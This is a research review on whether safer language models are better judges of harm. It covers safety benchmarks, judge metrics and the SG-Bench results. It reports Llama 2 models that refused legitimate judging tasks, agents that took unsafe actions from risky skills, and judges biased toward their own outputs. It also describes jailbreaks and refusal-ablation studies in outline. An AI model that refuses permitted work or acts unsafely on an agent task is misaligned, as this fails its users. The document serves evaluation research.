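# Does a model's own harmlessness predict how accurately it judges harm?

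## What does it mean to be harmless, and what does it mean to judge harm accurately?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give help that their developers want them to withhold, including steps for making a weapon, a phishing email or a fake news story. To measure how often this happens, researchers send a model hundreds or thousands of harmful requests and count the harmful answers. Reading that many answers takes people a long time, so researchers usually have a second language model do it. This second model, called a safety judge, labels, scores or ranks text by how harmful it is. Behaving safely and judging safety accurately are different properties, though it is natural to suppose that a model which does one will also do the other. Each needs a definition before anyone can check whether they go together.

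*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 both to answer harmful requests and to judge answers to them. Zhang sent the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test collection, to six models, including Sonnet 4.6. If a request is for help with a cyberattack, Sonnet 4.6 might refuse, write working code, or do something in between. As a judge, it receives the same request, an answer already written by another model, such as DeepSeek V3, and a definition of harm, and it labels the answer harmful or not harmful. A model's harmlessness is how rarely it produces harmful content when it answers requests itself. Its accuracy as a judge is how well it distinguishes harmful answers from those that are not, a task in which it has nothing to withhold.

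### Measuring harmlessness

The usual measure of harmlessness is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that, in a judge's verdict, the model fulfilled. *ACTR* (2026), a paper on safety across languages, writes it as

ASR = (1/|D|) × Σ I(Q)

where D is the set of requests, and I(Q) equals 1 if the response to request Q fulfils its malicious intent and 0 if the model refuses. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model on purpose to find its failures, and 66 of them reported this rate.

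Developers tend to publish the inverse of this measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a harmless response rate, the share of harmful prompts for which the response did not facilitate the harm. The model scored 94.67% when testers reached it directly through the programming interface and 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where standing instructions include safety guidance. The rate therefore describes a model in a particular configuration. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar measure, the safe completion rate, based on whether a model's responses and actions stay within the company's safety policies.

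These numbers mean little alone, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Testers therefore also measure the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Of the five Claude models that Anthropic compared through the API, Fable 5.1 had the worst harmless response rate but the best over-refusal rate, at 0%. Some test sets measure over-refusal specifically. QCRI's *OR Bench*, for example, consists of safe prompts that contain alarming words, and a judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, decides whether each response accepts or refuses.

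Both halves of the measurement therefore rely on a model judge, which creates a problem for the main question. In *ACTR*, OpenAI's GPT-4o determines the value of every I(Q). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalises the problem by distinguishing an ideal criterion s, for whether a response really is an instance of the undesirable behaviour, from the judge J that stands in for it. Researchers want to draw conclusions about s, but an attack success rate is an average of J's judgments.

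The two can differ greatly. In Zhang's experiment, Sonnet 4.6 graded answers from six models, including itself, under twelve sets of instructions that shared one definition of harm but differed in wording and layout. Sonnet's measured harmful-response rate ranged from 4.8% to 21.9% for the same answers. It was rated safer than another model, GLM-5, under some instructions and less safe under others. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which instructions gave the most accurate ratings.

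Wan and colleagues had eight judges assess the same outputs from two older Llama models under attack, and one of them labelled 1,040 of the responses by hand. The hand labels put the attack success rate at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other, while the judges' estimates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge found Llama-2 more vulnerable and another found Llama-3 more vulnerable, but only the second difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

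Anthropic calls its own grading "deliberately conservative". In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose for an illegal drug but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's evaluation flagged many such responses for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. A more lenient judge would have given the same model a higher harmlessness score. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, partly because the graders change.

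If every model graded its own answers, a model that seldom calls anything harmful would give itself a low attack success rate. Harmless models would then appear to be lenient judges even if harmlessness and leniency were unrelated. A fair test of whether harmless models judge well needs a harmlessness score from a judge outside the group of models being compared.

### Four judging tasks

Judges disagree partly because they are doing different tasks under one name. The simplest task is deciding whether a request is harmful, which requires only the user's words. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, wrote separate instructions for this task and had judges label each request safe, dual-use or unsafe. All six judges labeled fewer than 10% of requests about violence and crime safe. On requests for advice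 in regulated fields and for automated decisions about people, Google's Gemma labeled 13% safe and Meta's Llama 81%. Much of that gap arises because Gemma readily chose the dual-use label.

Judging whether a response is harmful differs from judging the request, since a model can answer a harmful request harmlessly. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a model asked for fake news writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. They find that judging responses mixes the question of whether the model did what the request asked with the question of whether the output could cause harm. The judges they tested weigh the two differently. HarmBench's classifier looks for an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 checks whether the text itself is unsafe.

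Researchers often treat refusal as a stand-in for safety, and the crudest judges only search a response for phrases such as "I cannot". But a response can be harmless without being a refusal. The joke about the Tesla contains no refusal, so a phrase search counts it as a successful attack. OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scored each response without the request, made the opposite mistake of flagging refusals as harmful. It flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the human labels did not count as harmful. The phrase search identified 32 of those as refusals, most of them refusals to help with bombs or other weapons. Vishnubhotla and colleagues have their judges assess refusal and safety separately. Almost none of the responses to the regulated-advice questions were refusals, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most of them unsafe and the other judges did not.

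The fourth task is to decide which of two responses is safer, or whether they are tied. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tests this with 2,303 pairs of responses, each with three human verdicts. A judge can pick the safer response, even when both are very harmful, without deciding how much harm is too much. Good results on this task therefore don't show how the same judge would behave when it has to decide whether a single text is harmful.

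### Where judges work

Researchers mostly use judges to score models' answers on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Of the 76 papers in the review by Wan and colleagues, 51% used specified classifiers, 46% used language models as judges and 17% used human annotation, often in combination. A judging model may be a prompted judge, which is a general chat model instructed to grade, like Sonnet 4.6 in Zhang's experiment. It may instead be a fine-tuned classifier, such as Llama Guard, which has been trained further on labelled examples to detect harmful text. The judge and the model it grades often belong to the same family. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for political even-handedness, for example, a Claude grader scored the answers, including whether Opus 5 had refused.

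Judges also shape models during training. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues had a model grade responses against written rules and used the grades as part of the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. OpenAI lists changes to grading during reinforcement learning among the alignment improvements in GPT-6 Astra. A judging error that would only distort a score in a benchmark can teach the next model to repeat it when the judge's grades are used as a reward.

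The third use is filtering live traffic. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes detection systems that run on prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents two downloadable models that label content under a policy the user supplies. A filter has to trade off missing harmful content against blocking harmless content. Because Fable 5.1 is strong at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for its cybersecurity filters and accepted that they would block some harmless work.

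### Measuring a judge

Suppose three judges are tested on 1,000 responses, 100 of which are harmful according to labels that everyone accepts. Judge P flags 95 of the harmful responses and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Judge Q flags 60 of the harmful responses and only 9 of the harmless ones. The third judge never flags anything.

| | Judge P | Judge Q | Judge that never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged (of 100) | 95 | 60 | 0 |
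| Harmless responses flagged (of 900) | 90 | 9 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 95.1% | 90% |
| Precision | 51% | 87% | undefined |
| Recall | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.9 | 2.6 | undefined |
| Threshold, c | −0.2 | 1.0 | undefined |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. It can be misleading when most responses are harmless. In the last column, a judge that calls every response harmless gets 90%, half a percentage point less than P.

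Precision and recall measure performance on the harmful class only. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, which is 95 of 185 for P and 60 of 69 for Q. Recall, also known as the hit rate, is the share of harmful items that the judge flags. Researchers often combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.67 for P and 0.71 for Q. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, points out that F1 does not show where a judge's errors come from. Its comparison of safety filters therefore plots recall against specificity, the share of safe content that a filter lets through. P's specificity is 90% and Q's is 99%.

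Cohen's kappa compares the judge with the labels as if they were two raters, and subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, or accuracy, and pₑ is the agreement expected if two raters flagged items at the same rates but independently. P flags 18.5% of the items, and 10% are labeled harmful. By chance, P and the labels would agree on flagging 1.85% of items and passing 73.35%, so pₑ is 0.752 and κ is (0.905 − 0.752) / (1 − 0.752), or 0.62. The judge that never flags gets a κ of exactly zero, which is appropriate because it agrees with the labels no more often than chance predicts.

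Kappa can also mislead when one label dominates. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same text in six languages, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two raters. The judge Command-A was consistent 99.89% of the time on whether the regulated-advice responses were refusals, but its alpha was 0.00. Nearly every verdict was "no", so chance alone would produce almost all of that agreement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore report raw agreement alongside alpha.

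All of these measures mix two things that signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with people listening for faint signals, keeps apart. The theory assumes that each item gives the judge some amount of evidence of harm, more on average for harmful items than for harmless ones, and that the judge flags an item when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in units of their spread. The threshold, written c, is where the judge draws its line relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

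d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless items that the judge flags), and z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For P these rates are 0.95 and 0.10, so d′ is 1.64 + 1.28, or about 2.9. For Q they are 0.60 and 0.01, so d′ is 0.25 + 2.33, or about 2.6. P's threshold is slightly negative, so P is a strict judge, meaning it flags items on little evidence, while Q is lenient.

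Q is more accurate than P, even though P is more sensitive, because Q's threshold suits a test set where harm is rare. If P raised its threshold until it also flagged only 9 harmless items, the theory predicts that it would still catch about 73 of the harmful ones, against Q's 60, and its accuracy would rise to 96.4%, above Q's. Which judge is more accurate also depends on the share of harmful items. If half the responses were harmful and both judges kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, P would be right 92.5% of the time and Q 79.5%. They would be equally accurate if about a fifth of the items were harmful. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that grades earthquake-style building damage, similarly warns that when a test contains many dangerous cases, flagging more readily can raise a model's recall, accuracy and F1 even if its ability to tell cases apart stays the same or gets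 worse.

Accuracy and d′ can also rank judges differently in real data. From the counts that Wan and colleagues report, HarmBench's classifier missed 21 of the 48 responses that the human annotator had marked harmful and wrongly flagged 6 others, which gives an accuracy of 97.4% and a d′ of about 2.7. The search for refusal phrases missed 7 and wrongly flagged 27, for an accuracy of 96.7% and a d′ of about 3.0. A researcher would therefore choose the classifier by accuracy but the phrase search by d′, although with only 48 harmful items, chance could account for both gaps.

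A judge's threshold can also shift a lot on its own. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each recommendation came with an account of the care taken in making it, and they varied how detailed this account was. The models caught between 99.3% and 100% of the planted errors at every level of detail. But as the accounts grew longer, the most susceptible model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to wrongly rejecting 96%. The task didn't involve harm, but a judge of harm that rejects more may likewise just be more suspicious.

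The formula for sensitivity, d′, assumes that the evidence is equally spread for harmful and harmless items, and a single pair of rates cannot show whether it is. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory in which the signal, here harm, varies more than the background, which would widen P's lead. Q would overtake P only if the evidence from harmless items were at least a third more spread out than the evidence from harmful ones. If a judge gives graded scores rather than just a yes or no, researchers can avoid the assumption by using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

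Rates of 0 and 1 are also a problem, because z is infinite for them. The common remedy, which *FearCaut-Qwen* uses, is to add 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total. This gives the judge that never flags a d′ of about 0.7, even though it doesn't distinguish harmful items from harmless ones at all. The figure is an artefact of having nine times as many harmless items as harmful ones, which is a good reason to look at the raw counts too.

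### The question

P's verdicts imply an attack success rate of 18.5% and Q's imply 6.9% for the same 1,000 responses, when the true rate is 10%. A researcher who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them, but few studies correct for differences in how the judge treats different authors. P's figures don't show whether it catches 95% of harmful responses from every model, or nearly all of those from other models and far fewer of its own. Self-preference, the tendency to rate one's own outputs higher than their quality warrants, can distort a comparison even when a judge's overall d′ is high.

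How a model's harmlessness relates to its judging also matters when choosing a judge. If safer models were more sensitive judges, a developer could choose one by its safety record. If they differed only in threshold, safer models would flag harm more or less readily without telling it from harmlessness any better, and changing the instructions or cutoff might remove the difference. If they differed in neither, the safety record would not help predict how a model judges harm.

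A clean test would measure how often each model in a group produces harmful content on the same requests, and how often it over-refuses, using a judge from outside the group. Every model would then grade the same labelled responses, with a record of who wrote each one, so that we could compute its sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c). We could then check whether models that produce less harmful content have higher sensitivity, a different threshold, or neither.

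## Why would a safer model be expected to judge harm better?

The expectation that safer models make better judges rests on an argument that researchers seldom write out in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. To refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, a model has to tell them apart.
2. Safety training rewards a model for refusing the right requests, so it improves the model's ability to recognise harm.
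3. That ability carries over to text that other people and other models write.
4. The safer of two models should therefore also be the more accurate judge of harm.

Selective refusal requires some recognition of harm, almost by definition. How much it requires, whether safety training improves that recognition, and whether it carries over to text written by others are empirical questions. A model deciding whether to refuse sees only a request, while a judge often has to assess an answer. The conclusion also needs an assumption missing from the list, that models differ in harmlessness because they differ in how well they recognise harm. If all models recognised harm equally well and some were simply more willing to help with it, their safety records would not predict how accurately they judge it.

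Refusing harmful requests may require less ability to recognize harm than it seems to. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), researchers took Llama 2 and Gemma models that had no safety training and began their replies with the first words of a refusal. The models' rate of harmful answers fell much closer to that of the safety-trained versions. Safety training seemed to act mostly on the first few words of a reply, so a model could learn to open with a refusal without learning much about harm, although it would still have to pick which requests to refuse.

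Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSkillRisk*, tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, on 263 risky "skills". These are packages of instructions and code that people share online, and each came with an ordinary task. To measure both conduct and recognition of risk, the researchers recorded how often an agent took an unsafe action and how often it warned the user about the risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted unsafely in only 20.5% of cases but warned the user in only 47.9%, which they call "incidental safety". Gemini 3.1 Pro warned the user in 72.6% of cases but acted unsafely more often, in 26.6%.

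Those two are exceptions. Across all 15 combinations of model and agent software, the ones that warned more also tended to act more safely, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 in the published scores. This fits the idea that acting safely depends on recognising harm. But warnings are an imperfect measure of recognition, because an agent can notice a risk and avoid it without mentioning it.

### Models that learn from their own judgements

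If judging and behaving draw on the same ability, a model's judgements should be able to improve its behaviour. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried this at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. To train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful answers, they wrote 16 short principles about harm and had models apply them.

The researchers began with a helpful-only model, one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask it to identify what is harmful in its answer, and it replies that hacking the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the answer, it advises against hacking the wifi. They repeated this critique and revision four times for each harmful prompt, then fine-tuned a pretrained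 model on the revised answers.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model read both answers along with one of the principles and chose the less harmful answer. The researchers combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons with human comparisons of helpfulness to train a preference model, which scores answers. They then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels.

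In the main version of this process, the feedback model was a pretrained model with no safety training. When the researchers wanted it to reason step by step before choosing, they used the helpful-only model instead. So a model that would have helped with the wifi request could judge well enough to train a harmless one.

Bai and colleagues also tested judging directly, on 438 pairs of answers that they had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Larger models picked the better answer more often, and step-by-step reasoning helped further. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would rival preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The judges were pretrained or helpful-only models, so the test could not show whether the harmless assistant would have judged better.

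The models' critiques give another reason to doubt that good conduct requires good judgement. Bai and colleagues found that these critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one, written after several revisions of an answer about shoplifting, the model objected that discussing the law so frankly might be too intense for young children. The revisions still made the answers less harmful, and writing a critique first made no noticeable difference for large models.

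Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a single model, Llama 2 70B, both to write answers and to score them. They first trained it on human-written answers and on examples of how to score answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a training pair, and direct preference optimisation made the model more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring one. The improved model then repeated the process.

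The model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs before it was trained on any scoring examples. Those examples raised agreement to 78.7% but left its answers about as good as before. Two rounds of self-training then raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4%, while its agreement with human rankings rose only to 81.7%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that better instruction-following made the model a better judge during self-training, when both abilities improved, but most of the gain in judging came from the scoring examples.

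The scoring instructions covered relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but not harm, so a clear and complete answer about how to poison someone could have earned full marks. Yuan and colleagues ran no safety evaluation. They suggest that later rounds of training could catch harder safety problems because the model's judging improves with training, which assumes that a better judge of quality is also a better judge of harm. A later method, SDGO, applies the same loop to safety by rewarding a model for answers that the model itself classifies as harmless.

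### Three rival predictions

If safer models do judge harm better, their safety training may not be the reason. More capable models might be both safer and better at judging harm. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*. They ranked 15 models as writers by having GPT-4o compare their answers with those of a baseline model. They then had each model judge the same kind of pairs, and ranked the models as judges by their agreement with GPT-4o. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 on a set of difficult, mostly technical prompts and 0.84 on a more open-ended set.

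Those figures exclude about half of the pairs, those on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. With those pairs included, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.74. GPT-4o was also the standard for both rankings, so a model with similar preferences would do well on both. The study measured how well models follow instructions and write good answers, which is much broader than harmlessness. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) also treats judging as part of general ability, but leaves the relation between a model's answers and its verdicts on the same problems to future work.

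Capability can explain a link between harmlessness and accurate judging only if it also makes models safer. In *OpenSkillRisk*, more capable models were generally safer. For example, when run in OpenAI's Codex software, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini acted unsafely in 39.2% of cases, compared with 19.4% for the stronger GPT-5.4. If capability explains the link, harmlessness should not predict accuracy among equally capable models. However, capability does not fully predict judging accuracy, since Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that larger models were not consistently better safety judges.

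Another possibility is that pretraining would already have taught a model to recognise harm, and safety training would change only its threshold for acting on that recognition. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested whether these abilities are separate. They estimated how much each parameter in a model contributed to harmful answers, then set the top contributors to zero, except those that mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing at most about one parameter in 100,000 sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers tried to force the models to give them. The models could still largely detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training "builds and calibrates a refusal gate without modifying the underlying capabilities".

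Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed OLMo-3 7B through 25 stages of its training. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity identified moral content with 100% accuracy at every stage, before and after safety training. The mechanism behind refusal appeared mostly during the later training. Removing it cut the model's refusal rate from 25% to zero but hardly changed its score on moral judgement (0.73 against 0.75). This is strong evidence that refusal and moral judgement are separable in that model. It is weaker evidence that safety training doesn't teach a model to recognise moral content, because the classifier's accuracy was already perfect and could not improve. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) makes the related point that a model made harmful by fine-tuning may still hold information about which content is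 harmful.

If only the threshold for flagging harm changes, a safer model would be a stricter judge but no better at telling harmful items from harmless ones. It could still score higher on accuracy if most of the test items were harmful. Neither study measured whether a greater tendency to refuse requests leads a model to flag more content as harmful. Safety training could even make a model less useful as a judge, since Orgad and colleagues found that their altered models sometimes refused when asked to detect or explain harm.

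The remaining possibility is that a model misses the same kinds of harm when it answers as when it grades. A model that fails to identify a certain kind of advice as dangerous will give that advice and approve it when another model gives it. The results by category in *OpenSkillRisk* fit this pattern. When a skill tried to take over the agent's controls, agents acted unsafely in 50% of cases on average and warned the user in only 19%. When a skill tried to send data to outsiders, agents acted unsafely in 19% and warned in 70%. Across the seven categories, agents nearly always warned users less often where they acted unsafely more often.

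Safety training could also create blind spots. Safety-trained models often apologise when they refuse, so they may learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this by showing judges two copies of an answer, one with an apology added at the start. The copies were equally harmful, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always called the apologetic copy safer, while Command R tended to prefer the copy without the apology. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) reports that models tended to misjudge whether answers from their own model family were refusals.

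If the same blind spots affect how a model answers and how it judges, a model with fewer of them would produce less harm and miss less of it, so safer models would have some advantage as judges. The advantage would vary by type of harm. A model could judge bomb-making instructions very well and medical advice poorly, and its overall safety score would not show the difference. It would also tend to miss harm in its own answers, since those contain the kinds of harm it fails to recognise.

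### Does anyone state the assumption?

Liu, Liu and Cohan come closest to making this argument. Their "key assumption" is that a model which is better at evaluating answers will also write better ones. But by better answers they mean ones people prefer in general, not specifically harmless ones, and they infer behaviour from judging, not judging from behaviour. Bai and colleagues write that AI supervision could work for very capable systems if "the supervisor remains aligned with our intended goals and constraints". A supervisor could meet that condition by applying the principles it is given faithfully, whether or not it would refuse a harmful request itself.

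Researchers who explain their choice of judge usually give reasons other than the model's own harmlessness. According to Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, many assume that the largest and most capable models judge best. This assumption can be badly wrong. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a common choice of judge, caught only about 22% of unsafe answers in Arabic.

Other researchers choose a judge for its independence. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge so that it would not come from the same developer as any model tested. They also had a person label 185 responses without seeing Claude's verdicts. Agreement between the person and Claude on whether a response gave harmful help had a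 Cohen's kappa of 0.86.

*CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of AI companions, chose its judge on measured reliability alone. People labelled 390 conversations as safe or unsafe, and three candidate judges labelled the same ones. The study chose Claude Sonnet 5, which had a kappa of 0.95 with the human labels, compared with 0.84 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.78 for GPT-4o.

Neither justification includes how safely Claude itself responds to harmful requests. Researchers who assume that a safer model judges harm better mostly don't say so, and some researchers clearly don't rely on the idea. Liu, Hui and colleagues used GPT-5.1 Codex Mini to evaluate every agent in their study, although it had the third-highest rate of unsafe actions among the 15 combinations they tested. They defend the choice by noting that different judges can agree closely.

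## When the same models are tested in both roles, do the safer ones judge better?

Few researchers have tested the same models on both producing and judging harmful text. The clearest test is *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024), which used 1,442 harmful requests to measure how often 13 models gave harmful answers and how often they misjudged answers prepared in advance. The models were Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and ten small open-weight models. Models that gave fewer harmful answers to plain requests tended to label harm more accurately, but most of that link comes from the three commercial models. Resistance to attack predicted accurate judging weakly or not at all.

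### How SG-Bench tested both roles

Each model answered the requests first as written and then inside six jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, for example by forbidding the model to refuse. A fine-tuned classifier, Llama Guard 7B, labeled which answers were harmful.

For the judging tests, Mou and colleagues needed one harmless and one harmful answer to each request. They got the harmless answers by sending the plain requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which refused them. For the harmful answers, they wrote an opening sentence that agreed to the request and had an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, continue from there.

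The models then did two tasks with these answers. In the labelling task, a model saw a request with one answer and called the answer safe or unsafe. In the choosing task, it saw both answers and picked the better one, having been told to put harmlessness first. Guessing would give a 50% error rate on either task. Declining to give a verdict counted as an error.

The table lists the models from most to least resistant to jailbreaks. Ranks are in brackets, with 1 the best, and tied models each get the average of their ranks.

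| Model | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, jailbreaks | Labelling errors | Choosing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.00% (2) | 0.02% (1) | 7.66% (1) | 4.30% (1) |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.08% (12) | 7.37% (2) | 42.96% (12) | 66.08% (13) |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.42% (7.5) | 8.54% (3) | 32.25% (8) | 31.62% (9) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.28% (5) | 11.75% (4) | 26.66% (6) | 56.24% (12) |
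| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.00% (2) | 13.56% (5) | 15.11% (3) | 6.45% (2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.00% (2) | 23.58% (6) | 10.64% (2) | 20.53% (8) |
| Qwen2 7B | 2.01% (11) | 25.08% (7) | 22.71% (5) | 11.44% (5) |
| Qwen 7B | 0.42% (7.5) | 26.88% (8) | 39.08% (10) | 52.70% (11) |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.69% (9) | 26.93% (9) | 15.19% (4) | 15.81% (7) |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 1.39% (10) | 35.46% (10) | 50.06% (13) | 9.36% (4) |
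| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.35% (6) | 39.35% (11) | 36.85% (9) | 46.60% (10) |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.07% (4) | 39.55% (12) | 31.66% (7) | 8.18% (3) |
| Mistral 7B | 2.70% (13) | 47.07% (13) | 40.43% (11) | 15.39% (6) |

### Do the rankings match?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 when one reverses the other to 1 when they are identical. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6ΣD² / (n(n² − 1))

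where D is the gap between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. For jailbreaks and labelling errors, the squared gaps add up to 224, so ρ is 1 − 1,344/2,184, or 0.38. With 13 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship and with none.

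The result also depends heavily on individual models. Removing Claude 3 Haiku, which ranked first in both roles, lowers the correlation to 0.22, while removing Llama 3 8B, which ranked second in one and twelfth in the other, raises it to 0.62. For the choosing task, the squared differences in rank add up to 418, which gives a correlation of −0.15.

Mou and colleagues also repeated the labelling task with three worked examples in the prompt, and again with an instruction to reason before answering. The correlations between harmlessness and accurate judging for each version are:

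| Judging task | Plain requests, all 13 models | Plain requests, 10 open models | Jailbreaks, all 13 models | Jailbreaks, 10 open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Labelling, with examples | 0.49 | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.43 |
| Labelling, reasoning first | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.38 |
| Choosing | 0.33 | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The correlation of 0.72 for plain requests is statistically significant and is the best evidence in SG-Bench that safer models judge better. Plain requests may also be the fairer measure of harmlessness here, because refusing one mainly requires noticing that it is harmful, while a jailbreak also tests whether the model can resist pressure.

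But the models barely differed on plain requests. Mistral 7B, the worst, gave about 39 harmful answers to 1,442 requests, and Qwen1.5 14B gave one. The three commercial models gave none and were also the three best at labelling. They were probably generally more capable than the open models, which could explain both results. Among the ten open models, the correlation is 0.40, and it disappears when the prompt includes examples.

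Resistance to jailbreaks shows no such link. Among the ten open models, those that resisted best tended to make more errors in the choosing task, though the correlation (−0.64) falls just short of statistical significance. It depends heavily on the three Llama models, which resisted jailbreaks best but ranked sixth, ninth and tenth at choosing.

One problem is that neither harmlessness nor judging gave a stable ranking of the models. Their ranks on plain requests and on jailbreaks correlate at only 0.30, and their ranks on the two judging tasks correlate at 0.43. A high correlation between harmlessness and judging would be surprising when two measures of harmlessness agree so little. General answer quality is much more clearly related to judging. Besides the high correlations on their two main prompt sets, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between writing and judging on a third,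 more varied set.

### The models that fit, and those that do not

Claude 3 Haiku fits the assumption that safer models judge harm better. It gave a harmful answer to about two of the 8,652 jailbreak prompts and made the fewest errors on both judging tasks.

Llama 3 8B is the clearest exception. It gave harmful answers to only 7.4% of jailbreaks but mislabelled 43% of the prepared answers. It got 66% wrong in the choosing task, which is worse than guessing. Three worked examples reduced its labelling errors to 15.6% and its choosing errors to 23.4%. Three examples could hardly have taught it what harm is, so many of its errors probably came from misunderstanding the task or the required format.

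Llama 3 8B also judges poorly when the task doesn't depend on recognising harm. Liu and colleagues scored it lowest of 23 models at judging general answer quality, below even the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant showed it pairs of identical answers, it favoured the first over the second by a net 64 percentage points. Its poor result in SG-Bench is therefore weak evidence that resisting jailbreaks and recognising harm are unrelated, since a model can recognise harm and still be bad at comparing two texts.

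Qwen1.5 14B is an exception in the other direction. It gave harmful answers to almost 40% of jailbreaks, yet only Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo made fewer choosing errors. With examples in the prompt, it mislabelled 11.3% of answers, the lowest rate after Haiku's 6.1%.

Some errors were refusals to judge, which Mou and colleagues counted separately from wrong choices for five of the models. Llama 2 13B's 31.6% error rate in the choosing task combined refusals on 13.9% of the questions with wrong choices on 17.8%. It was wrong on about a fifth of the questions it answered. Mou and colleagues call the two Llama 2 models "over-aligned", meaning that safety training had made them refuse tasks they should have done. Such refusals would make a safer model a less useful judge without affecting how well it recognises harm.

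But refusals don't explain the results for the smaller Llama 2 7B, which refused only 3.6% of the questions and chose the harmful answer in 52.6%. Mou and colleagues also measured how well four models separated harmful from harmless answers internally, using the ratio of the spread within each group to the distance between the groups. A lower ratio means a cleaner separation. Llama 2 7B had a ratio of 1.63, almost the same as Qwen1.5 7B (1.67) and worse than InternLM2 7B (1.29). Qwen1.5 7B gave harmful answers to jailbreaks more than three times as often as Llama 2 7B. So Llama 2 7B was much safer than Qwen1.5 7B, but it did not separate harmful from harmless answers noticeably better, either internally or in its verdicts.

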